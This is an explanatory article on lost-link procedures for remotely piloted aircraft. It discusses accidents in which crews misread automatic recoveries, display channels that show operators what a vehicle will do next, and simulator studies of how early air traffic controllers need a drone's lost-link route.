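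The control station had two similar consoles, one for flying the aircraft and one for operating its camera. When the flying console locked up, the pilot transferred control to the other. Each console had a lever that controlled the engine's fuel supply when the console was flying the aircraft, and the camera's iris when it was operating the camera. The checklist therefore required the pilot to match the positions of the controls before transferring. He did not, and the lever on the second console was in the position that cuts off fuel, so the engine stopped.

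The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The crew then shut down the ground control station to trigger the aircraft's lost-link procedure, in which it was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course until someone restored contact. Without an engine, it could only descend. It sank below the ground antenna's line of sight, and the crew could not re-establish contact.

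So the crew relied on a lost-link climb that was impossible because the engine had stopped. The plan would have suited the problem they apparently thought they had, which was a faulty control station and a working aircraft. Shutting down the station also ended the telemetry, which was their best chance of finding out that the engine had stopped.

The NTSB attributed the accident to the pilot's failure to follow the checklist and to the absence of a flight instructor, since he was approved to fly the Predator B only with one present. It also cited repeated, unresolved console lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and the agency's poor oversight. It later recommended that the manufacturer provide clear visual and audible warnings of critical faults, including a stopped engine, and present them in order of urgency.

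The loss of a US Air Force RQ-4, a large surveillance drone, on 6 August 2021 also began with a workstation lockup. According to CHIRP, a British charity that collects confidential safety reports, the aircraft turned for home on a pre-programmed route but did not begin the descent the route required, because the pilot had failed to cut the control link from the locked workstation. It reached the final approach too high and automatically went around.

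A second pilot and an instructor then took control from another station. They entered an altitude override instead of commanding a new route, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone*. The aircraft continued along its missed-approach route, 4,000 feet above the programmed height, and neither of them recognised this. On a map, an aircraft on the right route at the wrong height looks as if it is following the plan. The RQ-4 could not descend fast enough, overshot the base and crashed.

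In one of the two accidents, the crew could have found the problem by checking whether the engine was running, and in the other by checking whether the aircraft was at the height its route required. In the 2010 Fire Scout flight towards Washington, by contrast, a software fault kept the aircraft from following its programmed return. Fern and colleagues cite that flight and the loss of an RQ-170 stealth drone in 2011 as cases where lost-link procedures did not run as the crews expected.

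### SOHO: a correct alarm switched off

SOHO is a joint NASA and European Space Agency (ESA) observatory that watches the Sun from about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. Its safe mode, called Emergency Sun Reacquisition, points the spacecraft at the Sun so that its solar panels keep producing power while controllers work out what went wrong. The designers intended this mode to keep the spacecraft safe for at least 48 hours without help from the ground.

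The recovery depended on gyroscopes, which measure rotation. The spacecraft used roll measurements from gyroscope A to control itself during the recovery, while gyroscope B detected excessive roll and could trigger the safe mode.

On 24 June 1998 the controllers ran a revised set of commands for calibrating the gyroscopes. The revision contained two errors. It left gyroscope B on a setting that made its reading twenty times too high, and it omitted the command to restart gyroscope A, which the team had stopped to prolong its life.

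1. B's exaggerated reading triggered the safe mode. The controllers found the wrong setting, corrected it and began the recovery, but did not notice that A was still stopped.
2. The spacecraft used A's output as if it were a real measurement of roll. It fired its thrusters to cancel a rotation that did not exist, and so began to spin.
3. B, now working properly, detected the spin and triggered the safe mode again.
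4. The controllers saw that the two gyroscopes disagreed. A indicated almost no roll, while B indicated a lot. They decided that B was faulty and switched it off, which also disabled the protection against excessive roll.
5. The spin increased until the spacecraft could no longer keep its panels pointed at the Sun. The controllers lost contact at 04:43 Universal Time on 25 June, about five and a half hours after the first alarm.

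A stopped gyroscope and a spacecraft that is not rolling can produce nearly the same reading, so the controllers could not tell from the displayed output whether gyroscope A was spinning. The joint NASA/ESA investigation board found that checking this at any time during the emergency would have prevented the loss. The controllers regained contact with SOHO in August and returned it to normal operation in September.

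The second alarm was correct, but the first had come from a wrong setting on the same gyroscope, B, so B understandably looked faulty again. The board criticised the controllers for making the decision without resolving the discrepancy, when the safe mode had been designed to give them time.

### Training, workload, crew roles and procedures

A misread display is only one explanation for these accidents, and gaps in training explain much of what happened to the Watchkeeper. The crew had never experienced a Watchkeeper leaving the runway, and their simulator could not combine a missed ground contact, a runway departure and a video picture. It offered about 71 emergencies, while the real system had 760 failures and alerts.

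More training scenarios would probably help, but no course could cover every combination, since 760 failures and alerts make more than 288,000 pairs, even if many would never occur together. A better general understanding of the landing system might have helped more. The crew knew little about what it did after touchdown, and even an experienced instructor struggled to find information in the electronic reference document. The review by Lynch and colleagues reports a suggestion that crews should have a dedicated manual.

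Workload was also high. The control station held five people instead of the three the pilots were used to, and the extra conversation added to the pilots' work. The spare pilot said "engine cut" just after the first pilot had announced it, and the pilots could not tell who had spoken or whether it was an instruction. The SOHO controllers had hours, so time pressure measured in seconds cannot explain that case. Heavy workload may still have contributed there, since the board also criticised the staffing and the crowded schedule of operations.

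The evidence on whether a second person helps is mixed. The Watchkeeper instructor had told the first pilot to take ownership of the flight, which may be why the pilot did not ask him before cutting the engine. Asking might not have helped, because the others in the station had misunderstood the situation in the same way. The NTSB thought the instructor's absence mattered at Nogales, but the instructor present in the RQ-4 accident also failed to recognise what the aircraft was doing. A second person is most useful if they are looking at different information.

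Problems with procedures are a more specific explanation, though they differed in each case. The Watchkeeper cards lacked a check, the Predator pilot skipped an existing one, and the SOHO team had removed a necessary command without properly reviewing the change. For the Watchkeeper, the simplest remedy might have been a line on each card requiring the pilot to confirm free roll before cutting the engine. It would have directed the pilot to the right display, even though the caption was small and silent. It would also have delayed the engine cut by a second or two if the aircraft really was on the grass.

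The display remains a strong part of the explanation for the Watchkeeper accident, and the official report listed it as a contributing factor. It showed the information, but the crew did not notice it. Lynch and colleagues suggest a larger or more prominent alert, an added sound, and perhaps switching the video off during landing. They also cite work by Osga and McWilliams (2015) on a control display for uncrewed ships, in which the rear camera view could distract operators from visual tasks. This gives some outside support to the idea that the video distracted the Watchkeeper crew. Experiments would be needed to test whether a crew already listening to several voices would notice an added sound.

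These explanations are compatible. Better training, a free-roll check or a more noticeable alert might each have saved WK050 on its own, so showing that one would have worked does not show that the others were unimportant.

### What selected accidents can show

These three accidents prove that this kind of failure is possible, and their details show how it can happen. They cannot show how common it is, because they were chosen for this section on the basis that somebody misread a recovery in each.

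Accident reports also leave out most of the relevant cases. If a Watchkeeper crew believes that an aircraft has landed, hesitates for a few seconds and then sees it climbing, there is no crash to investigate. Forces News reported that five of the fleet of 54 had been wrecked, but estimating the risk of misreading a go-around would require knowing how many go-arounds there had been and what the crews believed during each. These cases also don't show how often an operator prevented an accident by overriding an automatic recovery that was actually failing.

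Larger collections of accidents provide a little more evidence. In a review cited by Lynch and colleagues, Oncu and Yildiz (2014) classed 38 per cent of the causal factors in 68 US military drone accidents as unsafe acts. Errors of judgement or decision made up 53 per cent of those acts, or about a fifth of all the causal factors. This category is much wider than misreading an automatic recovery, because a crew can make a bad decision while understanding what the aircraft is doing.

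## Which channels can tell an operator what the system will do next?

In a 1990 paper, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued against responding to accidents like these by automating less. In the paper's title, he attributed the problem to "inappropriate feedback and interaction, not 'over-automation'". He asked readers to imagine an airline captain who hands control either to the autopilot or to the first officer. From the captain's point of view, the flying is automatic in both cases. If the aircraft then begins to pull to one side, the autopilot silently corrects until it can correct no further. The first officer would also correct, but would soon mention that the wheel needed more and more turn.

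One of Norman's real cases was an airliner leaking fuel from one wing. The autopilot kept the wings level, which hid the growing imbalance until the captain noticed that the control wheel was sitting at an angle. Norman wanted automation to give operators the kind of continuous, low-key information that crew members give each other, rather than an alarm for every such correction. He accepted that this would be hard to design.

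In his examples, the pilot sits beside the automation. A remote pilot can lose the radio link that carries the feedback, and better display design would not restore it. For a lost-link procedure, the operator therefore has to get some of the information before the failure or from a calculation on the ground.

### The plan, briefed or displayed in advance

An operator who already has the plan can consult it without a link when a failure occurs. If the plan matches what is stored on the vehicle, it narrows the possible next actions to the programmed ones. The safest source is therefore a copy read back from the vehicle, including its timers and branches, rather than the document used to enter the plan.

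Plans become outdated as a flight progresses. Hobbs writes in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* that pilots may have to update the lost-link procedure as often as every ten minutes. In a focus group that Hobbs ran with two colleagues, one remote pilot described a procedure that was valid at the start of a flight but that nobody had updated since. If the link had failed later, the aircraft would have tried to fly through terrain to reach its next waypoint. The crew found the error when they handed over to the next operators.

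Pilots also change plans for good reasons that other people may not hear about. Another pilot's aircraft kept turning for home during short dropouts and wasting fuel, so the pilot set the timer to just under the length of the mission. A colleague who knew only the usual setting would have wrongly expected the aircraft to turn back.

Hobbs notes that a single climb or turn fits easily into a flight plan, while manoeuvres that change during the flight are harder to present to controllers. According to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*, the American standards body RTCA wrote the DO-400 guidance to make lost-link procedures as straightforward as the existing ones for radio failure. A common procedure would leave pilots and controllers with fewer individual plans to remember.

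### The current mode, its trigger and the state of the link

A mode display shows which step of the plan is active. It should also show what triggered that step, because "returning: no commands received" and "returning: low battery" describe the same movement but require different responses. Restoring the link may let the pilot cancel the return in the first case, but in the second the battery would still be low.

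A mode display depends on telemetry, so it can freeze if the downlink fails, as the position symbol can. It can also mislead the operator when a sensor reading is wrong, because it shows the state the software has computed, which may be wrong too. On the Watchkeeper that crashed in 2015, a mode display that correctly reported the software's state would have read "landed" while the aircraft was still flying.

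The operator can also prepare for a mode change if the display shows that its trigger is getting close. Hobbs and Lyall (2014), in *User Interaction with the CNPC Link*, analysed the remote pilot's job to find out what information the radio equipment has to supply. (CNPC stands for control and non-payload communication, the radio link that carries commands and relays the pilot's conversations with air traffic control.) Their key requirements were:

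- an alert when the link is lost
- the current quality and latency (delay) of the link
- information from which the pilot can anticipate the link's quality as the aircraft moves

The last requirement gives the pilot time to act. If a ridge will block the signal in four minutes, the pilot can climb or correct the stored plan before then. Hobbs describes coverage maps that show areas without signal as shadows, but some pilots said they relied on a "snowy" camera picture to warn them. He found no published research on how best to keep pilots aware of the link's present and predicted state.

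Hobbs and Lyall's list was part of a NASA project to write guidelines for control stations. Hobbs and Shively explain in *Human Factor Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft* that some of the guidelines state what information a pilot needs and leave its form to the designer. For example, a pilot might need to see the link's signal strength and the geographical limits of its coverage. The designer would decide whether to show strength as text, a graphic or a sound, and how early to warn of a coming loss. This freedom suits a technology that is still changing, but it also means that a designer could satisfy the requirement for a lost-link alert with a single red light, which would not tell the pilot what the aircraft will do next.

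In *Considerations of Unmanned Aircraft System Procedures & Control Stations* (2017), Pankok, Bass and colleagues took on a similar task for fixed-wing drones heavier than 55 pounds. They sorted each item of information by how readily available it should be and by who or what can change it. A pilot who knows that the automation can change a setting has a reason to check it again. Experts reviewed the recommendations and walked through storyboards of flights, but Pankok and colleagues describe this as very early design work and call for simulator tests.

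### The planned path and the time left

A map of the planned path with a countdown to the next manoeuvre shows an operator where the vehicle will go and when, which a mode label such as "waiting" does not. The display needs the stored route, the time left on the vehicle's own timer, and the conditions that could send the vehicle down another branch. Hobbs suggests that controllers could also see a countdown in the data block beside the aircraft's symbol on their screens. Simulator studies have since measured how much warning controllers need.

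A countdown can show an exact time and still be wrong. If the control station starts its clock when it raises the alert, but the aircraft started its timer ten seconds earlier, the aircraft will turn while the display still shows ten seconds. A second failure can also start a different action before the countdown ends. The display should therefore show whether the time comes from the vehicle or from an estimate on the ground, and which events would end the countdown early.

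Fighter pilots already use a display that shows how soon an automatic action will begin. The US Air Force began fielding the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on its F-16s in 2014. The system repeatedly calculates the path of an emergency recovery, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up hard, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. The recovery begins when any further delay would bring that path too close to the ground. In the last seconds before the recovery, two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other, meeting as it starts.

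The gap between the chevrons closes faster if the pilot steepens the dive and opens again if the pilot pulls up, so it suits a deadline that the operator can change. A lost-link timer runs down whatever the pilot does, and digits are enough to show that. The F-16 pilot also has little doubt about what will happen at the deadline, because the system has essentially one response.

An error in the terrain map would make the chevrons misleading. They also can't help a pilot who has passed out from high g-forces, one of the people the system is meant to save, but the recovery works without that pilot's attention. The chevrons are for a pilot who is awake and diving on purpose, who can use them to see how close the aircraft is to taking over and pull out first.

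### Reasons, and Grice's maxims

A stated reason helps the operator decide whether the behaviour is planned or faulty, and whether it is likely to last. Shively and colleagues point out that the right response to a weak link may depend on whether terrain is blocking the signal, someone is jamming it or the aircraft's own payload is interfering. Alerts often omit the reason. *Link Loss (LTE)*, Lamprecht's draft manual page for delivery drones, lists signal degradation, hardware failure and server failure as possible causes of the same "C2 Lost" announcement.

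To state a reason, the system has to diagnose the fault, which is harder than detecting it. A faulty sensor can produce a clear but wrong explanation, and even a correct explanation may be too long to read before the vehicle acts.

Eriksson and Stanton (2015), in *When communication breaks down or what was that?*, took their rules for such messages from the philosopher Paul Grice. In 1975 Grice proposed four maxims that people follow when they cooperate in conversation. Applied to a drone that has lost its link, they would work roughly as follows:

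- Quantity: give as much information as the listener needs and no more. "Link lost" is too little if the aircraft is about to turn.
- Quality: say only what is true and what you have evidence for. A frozen position shown as current breaks this rule.
- Relation: say what is relevant now. The time to the next turn matters more than the maintenance code of the failed radio.
- Manner: be brief, orderly and unambiguous. "Returning" is ambiguous if the aircraft could be returning to its route or to its base.

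Eriksson and Stanton tested the maxims on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. The autopilot disconnected, probably because ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. None of the messages on the pilots' fault display gave this reason. The only message related to speed was a reminder of the maximum speed, which the pilots could have taken to mean that they were flying too fast. Eriksson and Stanton judged that the display broke all four maxims at that point.

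The stall warning is more instructive for contingency procedures. It sounded about five seconds after the autopilot disconnected, then stopped about three seconds later, although the pilot was still pulling the nose up. The computers were designed to ignore the sensors that trigger the warning when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, and the faulty reading had fallen below that. A pilot could take the silence to mean that the danger had passed. The drone's link light in the earlier example is misleading in the same way, because it turns green while the aircraft is still flying home.

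Eriksson and Stanton recommend showing the angle of attack (the wing's angle to the oncoming air) as soon as a stall warning sounds, and keeping it displayed until a pilot acknowledges it. They also want clearer signals when the flight controls change mode. In this case, the control system had switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. The display showed the change but not how it would affect handling the aircraft.

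The maxims work well as a checklist, but this analysis does not show that following them would have saved the flight. Eriksson and Stanton knew the outcome when they judged the messages. By their own account, the stall warning at first followed the maxims, and one of the pilots still responded, "What is that?" The right quantity of information also depends on what the listener already knows, which a human colleague can often guess but a display usually can't detect. Experiments on reasons and transparency test more directly whether explanations help.

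### A window to confirm or veto

Some systems announce an action and give the operator time to respond. They either wait for the operator to confirm the action or go ahead unless the operator vetoes it. A lost-link procedure can't wait for confirmation, since the pilot has no way to send it. PX4's hover before a return flight is closer to a veto window, because the user can override the return during the hover.

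A window of either kind needs a working command link, a clear statement of the proposed action, and a deadline. It makes clear whether the operator still has a choice, but it can be too short to use. Hobbs gives round-trip delays of a second or more for satellite control, so a ten-second window leaves at most nine seconds to notice the message, read it, decide and act. Shively and colleagues add that pilots respond more slowly with point-and-click controls than with a stick and throttle.

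In the same authors' account of collision avoidance, the pilot is normally responsible for the manoeuvre, but the aircraft must be able to act by itself if the pilot does not respond or the link fails. They say the handover needs further study. A pilot who sends a late command needs to know whether it will replace the automatic manoeuvre or arrive too late to take effect.

A veto can also stop a correct action, as the Watchkeeper crew in effect did by cutting the engine. A veto control should therefore display the action it will stop. If the engine-cut button had displayed "go-around in progress", the pilot could at least have seen the information he was missing.

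### Signals to third parties

A transponder code or a car's hazard lights can work without the operator's link, because the vehicle only has to detect the trigger and then signals directly to the people around it. But most such signals, including code 7400, do not show what the vehicle will do next. Hazard lights do not show whether a car is about to stop or has already broken down.

Remote pilots can supply the details by voice, but on many aircraft the pilot's radio calls travel through the same link as the commands. One crew told Hobbs and his colleagues that the link failed while they were talking to air traffic control, and they then realised they did not have its telephone number. Finding it took a few minutes, by which time an aircraft with a short timer would already have turned.

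The pilot can also use the telephone to get information. A controller's radar may still show an aircraft whose telemetry has stopped, so the controller may know where it is when the pilot does not.

### Predicting the vehicle's position from the ground

When telemetry is lost, the control station can still calculate where the vehicle should be. The simplest method starts from the last reported position and moves the vehicle's symbol along the stored route at the expected speed. DroneUp has its crews record the time and the aircraft's last known battery level, altitude, heading and speed to help recover it. These figures are a good starting point for a prediction, though the last heading is useful only until the next turn. The battery level gives a limit on how long the aircraft can stay up.

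A small drone's procedure is short enough to work through by hand. In Edinburgh Napier University's drone manual, the aircraft enters its failsafe mode three seconds after losing the link, climbs to 20 metres if it is lower than that, and flies straight back to its launch point. It hovers there for 15 seconds and then descends. If the drone is 300 metres away, already above 20 metres, and returns at 10 metres per second, it should arrive about 33 seconds after losing the link and start descending at about 48 seconds. If nobody can see it after a minute, the pilot has reason to suspect that it is not following the procedure.

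Wind makes longer predictions less reliable. Suppose a larger drone with an airspeed of 120 knots is flying into a 20-knot headwind, so its ground speed is 100 knots. After it turns back, the wind is behind it and its ground speed rises to 140 knots. A display that kept using the last reported 100 knots would place it four nautical miles short of its true position after six minutes.

The prediction also assumes that the aircraft is following the plan. It would have shown the Navy's Fire Scout returning to base while the helicopter was flying towards Washington. A ground-side prediction should therefore look different from a measured position on the map, show a growing area of uncertainty rather than a sharp symbol, and include the other branches the aircraft might have taken. An independent sighting, from radar or an observer, can confirm the prediction or show that something is wrong.

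### The channels compared

| Channel | Data it needs | Ambiguity it removes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan briefed or displayed in advance | The procedure stored on the vehicle, with timers and branches | Which actions are possible | Stale plan, undisclosed changes, forgotten branches |
| Current mode and trigger | Live telemetry and correct sensors | Whether the procedure has started, which step is active and why it began | Frozen display, or software that has reached a false conclusion |
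| Planned path and countdown | Stored route, time left on the vehicle's timer, branch conditions | Where and when the next manoeuvre will happen | Clocks that disagree, or a second failure that changes the action |
| Stated reason | A diagnosis of the fault | Whether the behaviour is planned and how long it may last | Wrong sensor, wrong diagnosis, no time to read |
| Window to confirm or veto | Working command link, named action, deadline | Whether the operator still has a choice | No link, too little time, or a veto of a correct action |
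| Signal to third parties | Detection of the trigger and a working transmitter or lights | Whether the vehicle is behaving normally | One signal for many plans, or a receiver who doesn't know its meaning |
| Ground-side prediction | Last position and time, stored plan, expected speed, wind | Where the vehicle should be without telemetry | Stale plan, wrong wind, or a vehicle that is not following the plan |

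### One lost link, minute by minute

A hypothetical survey drone is cruising at 120 knots, or two nautical miles a minute, in still air. If it stops receiving commands, it will carry on for three minutes, fly to a rally point, circle there for ten minutes and then go home. It will keep to this plan until the pilot takes over, even if the signal returns.

At 14:00 the uplink fails, but telemetry keeps arriving. A "link lost" message alone warns the pilot not to rely on commands, but doesn't show which direction of the link has failed. The aircraft is still flying straight, though a pilot who knows the plan expects a turn in about three minutes. A mode display reading "waiting: no commands received" also shows that the fault is in the uplink and that the timer is running, and a countdown shows the exact time left. If the stated reason is terrain blocking the signal, the pilot can also expect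 the link to return once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. A veto button would be useless without an uplink, so the display should show it as unavailable.

Nothing visible changes at 14:01 or 14:02, so a pilot who has only the bare message cannot tell whether the aircraft is about to turn or will carry on indefinitely. With the plan and the countdown, the pilot can tell the controller by telephone where the aircraft will go and when.

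At 14:03 the aircraft turns towards the rally point, 12 nautical miles away, and its transponder code changes to 7400. A pilot who has only the bare message sees the turn on the map and may take it for a new fault. The mode display changes to "flying to rally point", and the path display gives an arrival time of 14:09. The controller learns from the code that the link is lost, but learns about the rally point only from the pilot's call.

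At 14:04 the aircraft is ten miles from the rally point. At 14:05, with eight miles to go, the downlink fails as well, and the symbol, the mode and the aircraft's own countdown all freeze. The ground-side prediction keeps updating, showing six miles to go at 14:06 and four at 14:07. By then the frozen symbol is four miles out of date. If the aircraft's speed could be 10 knots higher or lower than expected, the prediction is uncertain by about a third of a mile.

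At 14:08 the aircraft should be two miles away, and at 14:09 it should begin to circle. Because of the same uncertainty in speed, it may arrive about 20 seconds early or late, so it should leave for home within about 20 seconds of 14:19. At 14:10 the controller confirms by telephone that radar shows it circling, and at 14:11 it is still predicted to be circling.

At 14:12 both directions of the link return, and the "link lost" message disappears. The mode display reads "circling: take control to end procedure", and the countdown shows seven minutes until the aircraft leaves for home. A pilot with only the "link lost" message would probably assume that control had returned with the link. The pilot can now stop the procedure or let it continue. Before taking over, the pilot should check the controls, because Hobbs warns that inputs made during the outage could cause a sudden change once the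 link is back.

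## How early do air traffic controllers need to know a drone's lost-link route?

In the flight just described, a pilot who knew the plan could telephone the controller one or two minutes before the aircraft turned. For a controller of high-altitude traffic, that is probably too late. In an FAA simulation, controllers who received a lost-link route by voice took almost four minutes on average to finish entering it into their computer. The researchers recommended that controllers have the route within two minutes of the lost-link code appearing and at least four minutes before the first turn. The four-minute figure has better support than the two-minute one.

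### Two delays and three ways to deliver a route

The simulation concerned en route controllers, who handle aircraft cruising between airports. Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements En Route Human-in-the-Loop*, divided the time before the drone's first turn into two delays:

- T1 runs from the moment the transponder shows 7400 until the controller receives the lost-link route. It lasted one or four minutes.
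- T2 runs from then until the aircraft first leaves its original route. It lasted two or four minutes.

The ten participants were working controllers from seven American facilities, with a median of 24.5 years' experience. All but one had handled drones in their jobs. Each managed a simplified version of a busy sector in northern California, at 24,000 feet and above. A second controller often helps with this work, but the researchers had each participant work alone to see the full effect on one person.

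The controller received the lost-link route, a list of seven navigation points and airways, on paper, by voice, or through automation. For paper, someone playing a supervisor handed over a written copy. For voice, the pilot read the route over the radio and the controller read it back. For automation, a "T" appeared next to the aircraft, and the controller could click it to see and accept the new route.

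After receiving the route, the controller had to enter it as an amendment to the drone's flight plan so that the computer and the neighbouring sectors would have it too. Controllers with automation could do this with a click, while those who had the route on paper or by voice had to type it in.

Each controller worked through all twelve combinations of delays and delivery methods, plus one run in which the drone lost its link but kept to its flight plan and one in which no link failed. Before each run, the controllers received a sheet listing T1 and the total time to the first turn if a link failed, but they didn't know whether one would fail.

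The researchers also made the turn easy to locate. They considered having the drone turn after a set time, but chose a named point on its existing route instead. A controller can enter an amendment from a known point straight away. If the turn depends on a timer, its position is uncertain, and the controller may need a countdown and several amendments. Many of the procedures described earlier use timers, so controllers may need more time with those than they did in this study.

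### What the controllers did with the time

Automation had the best results on almost every measure. The ratings below are averages on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 10 (extremely high), and times are counted from when the route was delivered.

| Measure | Voice | Paper | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall safety | 7.7 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| Overall situation awareness | 7.7 | 8.4 | 9.4 |
| Workload caused by the lost link | 5.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
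| Time to first amendment | 105 s | 43 s | 58 s |
| Time to final amendment | 228 s | 110 s | 63 s |

The time between the first and final amendments, which shows how much correcting the controllers had to do, averaged about two minutes with voice delivery and four seconds with automation. Controllers complained that copying down a long route, reading it back and typing it in kept their heads down and gave them several chances to make a mistake. Automation was slower than paper only for the first entry, perhaps because a small "T" is easier to overlook than a sheet of paper. One controller never noticed the "T" and so never entered the route.

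Controllers entered many amendments after the drone had already begun its turn, especially when the pilot delivered the route by voice and T2 was two minutes. Thompson and colleagues plot the individual times but don't give the percentage that were late in their main text. The average for voice was 228 seconds, longer than the 120 seconds available. They write that the average for routes given on paper also equalled or exceeded the shorter T2, but their figure of 110 seconds is slightly below it. Controllers completed nearly all amendments within seven minutes, though the slowest took more than ten.

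In the voice runs, the controller could also still talk to the drone's pilot, whereas in the paper and automation runs radio contact was lost along with the link. The study therefore cannot fully separate the effect of dictating a route from the effect of having a pilot on the radio. When asked about losing contact with the pilot, the controllers gave an average score of 4.3, close to the neutral score of 5, which suggests that dictation was the main problem.

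The study did not show that late information made the simulated traffic less safe. Aircraft came closer together than the rules allow only three times, and none of those cases involved the drone that had lost its link. The controllers also rated their current workload on a keypad every three minutes. These ratings did not differ reliably between delivery methods or rise reliably while the controllers waited for a route, but they fell once the drone had turned onto its lost-link route. The case for automation therefore rests on entry times and on ratings given after each run.

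### Where the two-minute limit comes from

Controllers said they could wait up to four minutes for the route, but they didn't like waiting that long. At the end of the study, they rated the effect of a one-minute T1 at 8.4 and that of a four-minute T1 at 3.7, on a scale where 5 was neutral.

The ratings controllers gave after each run did not consistently match this preference. When the route came on paper, controllers thought they had resolved the lost link more safely after a short T1 (9.4) than after a long one (8.2). When the pilot read it out, they rated the short T1 lower (7.5) than the long one (8.9). Some controllers said that one minute was not enough time to prepare after noticing the code. The long radio exchange also came during a busy part of the run.

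Thompson and colleagues give a two-minute T1 in their abstract, but nobody tested that value. In their detailed recommendations, they say that four minutes is acceptable and a shorter time would be better. Two minutes is a reasonable compromise between a delay that controllers disliked and one that made voice delivery harder.

The argument for early delivery is stronger if the turning point is fixed. If the drone will turn six minutes after the code appears, a controller who gets the route after four minutes has two minutes left to act on it, and one who gets it after two minutes has four. Even a wait that the controller can tolerate may take up useful time.

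The ratings also give mixed support for a T2 of at least four minutes. Controllers rated the workload caused by the lost link higher with the two-minute T2 (5.2 against 4.6), but they also rated overall safety slightly higher (8.7 against 8.4). With ten participants and dozens of comparisons, the 0.3-point difference in safety is weak evidence. The amendment times are better evidence, since they show that two minutes was often too short for the job. Controllers also said they wanted more time, and some pointed out that the simulated traffic put less pressure on them than real traffic can. Thompson and colleagues suggest that a T2 of around seven minutes may give controllers the best chance of being ready.

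### Why an earlier experiment found no effect

In the NASA simulation by Fern and colleagues, drones turned back as little as one minute after losing their link, sooner than in any of the FAA runs. Yet the twelve retired controllers managed the traffic about as well as when nothing went wrong. This result is compatible with the FAA's because the two experiments changed different things.

Fern and colleagues varied what the aircraft did, whereas the FAA researchers varied when controllers learned the route. In each of Fern and colleagues' contingencies, an alert prompted the drone's pilot to make a scripted call to the controller. The controllers had also heard beforehand that drones might turn back or keep to their course after losing a link. They never had to manage a drone whose pilot stayed silent, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when controllers have no information.

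Besides the three lost-link procedures described earlier, the experiment included an emergency landing after a drop in oil pressure and a baseline in which the drone flew normally. During the emergency landing, the drone descended up to 10,000 feet through several streams of traffic. Each controller completed all five conditions twice.

| Measure | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
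| Losses of separation per run | 0.46 (emergency landing) | 0.83 (return after one minute) |
| Time to accept an aircraft from the next sector | 57.5 s (keep course) | 62.7 s (emergency landing) |
| Time each crewed aircraft spent in the sector | 458 s (return after eight minutes) | 466 s (baseline) |
| Workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 (return after eight minutes) | 4.02 (baseline) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The times and workload ratings barely changed, and workload was highest when there was no contingency. The losses of separation are less reassuring, as the averages come to about 20 losses over 24 runs when the drone turned back after one minute, and about 11 over 24 runs of the emergency landing. That could easily be chance, particularly as the more drastic manoeuvre, the landing, had fewer losses. But if a gap that large is not significant, the experiment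 could also miss a difference that would matter to a regulator.

Fern and colleagues give several reasons to be cautious about their results. Even the baseline included a drone, which might already have raised the controllers' workload as far as it would go. The controllers were used to making room for slow police aircraft in this airspace, and the facility tends to attract people who enjoy heavy traffic. Most of the procedures were also FAA-approved and meant to disturb traffic as little as possible.

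I think the most serious problem is that the study had no deliberately disruptive condition, such as a drone circling in the middle of an arrival route. If the measures had shown no effect even then, the researchers would have known that the measures were too insensitive. Without such a test, they could not tell whether a procedure was harmless or the measures had missed the harm.

The controllers did show a clear preference when they ranked the four contingencies. For safety, efficiency and workload alike, they ranked the drone keeping its course first, followed by a return after eight minutes, a return after one minute and the emergency landing. Ranking procedures side by side can reveal differences that separate ratings miss, and the controllers may also have been thinking of harder traffic than they had in the simulator. Their preference for the later return agrees with the FAA controllers'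 wish for more time before the turn.

### Will the controller notice the code in time?

A route delivered by telephone or on paper also alerts the controller to the failure. If the transponder code is the only signal, the controller has to notice it first. Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues (2012), in *Unmanned Aircraft System Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, built a small model of this step. They were four master's students at George Mason University who also worked for MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government.

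Their data came from a MITRE simulation that had recorded how quickly controllers responded to "RDOF", the label for radio failure, flashing beside an aircraft. (Drones still used the radio-failure code for a lost link at the time.) The students fitted a curve to these reaction times and used it in a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability by drawing many random cases and counting the results. Each trial has three steps:

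1. Draw a random number U between 0 and 1.
2. Convert it into the number of seconds the controller takes to notice: t = 3 + 56.7 × (−ln U)^(1/1.14).
3. Compare t with the time of the drone's first manoeuvre, which was 180 seconds after the code appeared in their sample procedure.

A draw of U = 0.5 means the simulated controller notices after 44 seconds, and U = 0.1 means 121 seconds, both before the drone turns. U = 0.02 gives 191 seconds, which is too late. Over 200,000 trials, the controllers took an average of 57 seconds to notice, and 2.6 per cent had not noticed before the drone turned.

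For this question the random draws aren't strictly necessary, because the same curve gives the answer directly:

P(not noticed after t seconds) = exp(−((t − 3) / 56.7)^1.14)

This makes it easy to see what happens if the drone turns earlier or later.

| First manoeuvre after | Chance that the controller has not noticed |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 37% |
| 2 minutes | 10% |
| 3 minutes | 2.6% |
| 4 minutes | 0.6% |

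The average reaction time is a poor guide to this risk. When Dean and colleagues replaced their curve with a normal distribution that had almost the same average and a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the chance of a late discovery at three minutes fell from 2.6 per cent to zero, to two decimal places. The result depends on the few very slow responses, which are the hardest to estimate from a small set of reaction times. The students describe the available data as limited.

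The model also gives a 9.83 per cent potential for loss of separation from an undetected drone. This isn't a collision risk, because the model doesn't account for whether any two aircraft are on conflicting courses. The figure is close to the 10 per cent chance that the controller has still not noticed after two minutes, the earliest a conflict can occur in the students' model.

More importantly, the model stops when the controller recognises the failure. It assumes the controller then knows what the drone will do next, whereas the FAA controllers still had to get the route and enter it. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the pilot's call, which could alert a controller who had missed the code.

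### How much room an unpredictable drone takes up

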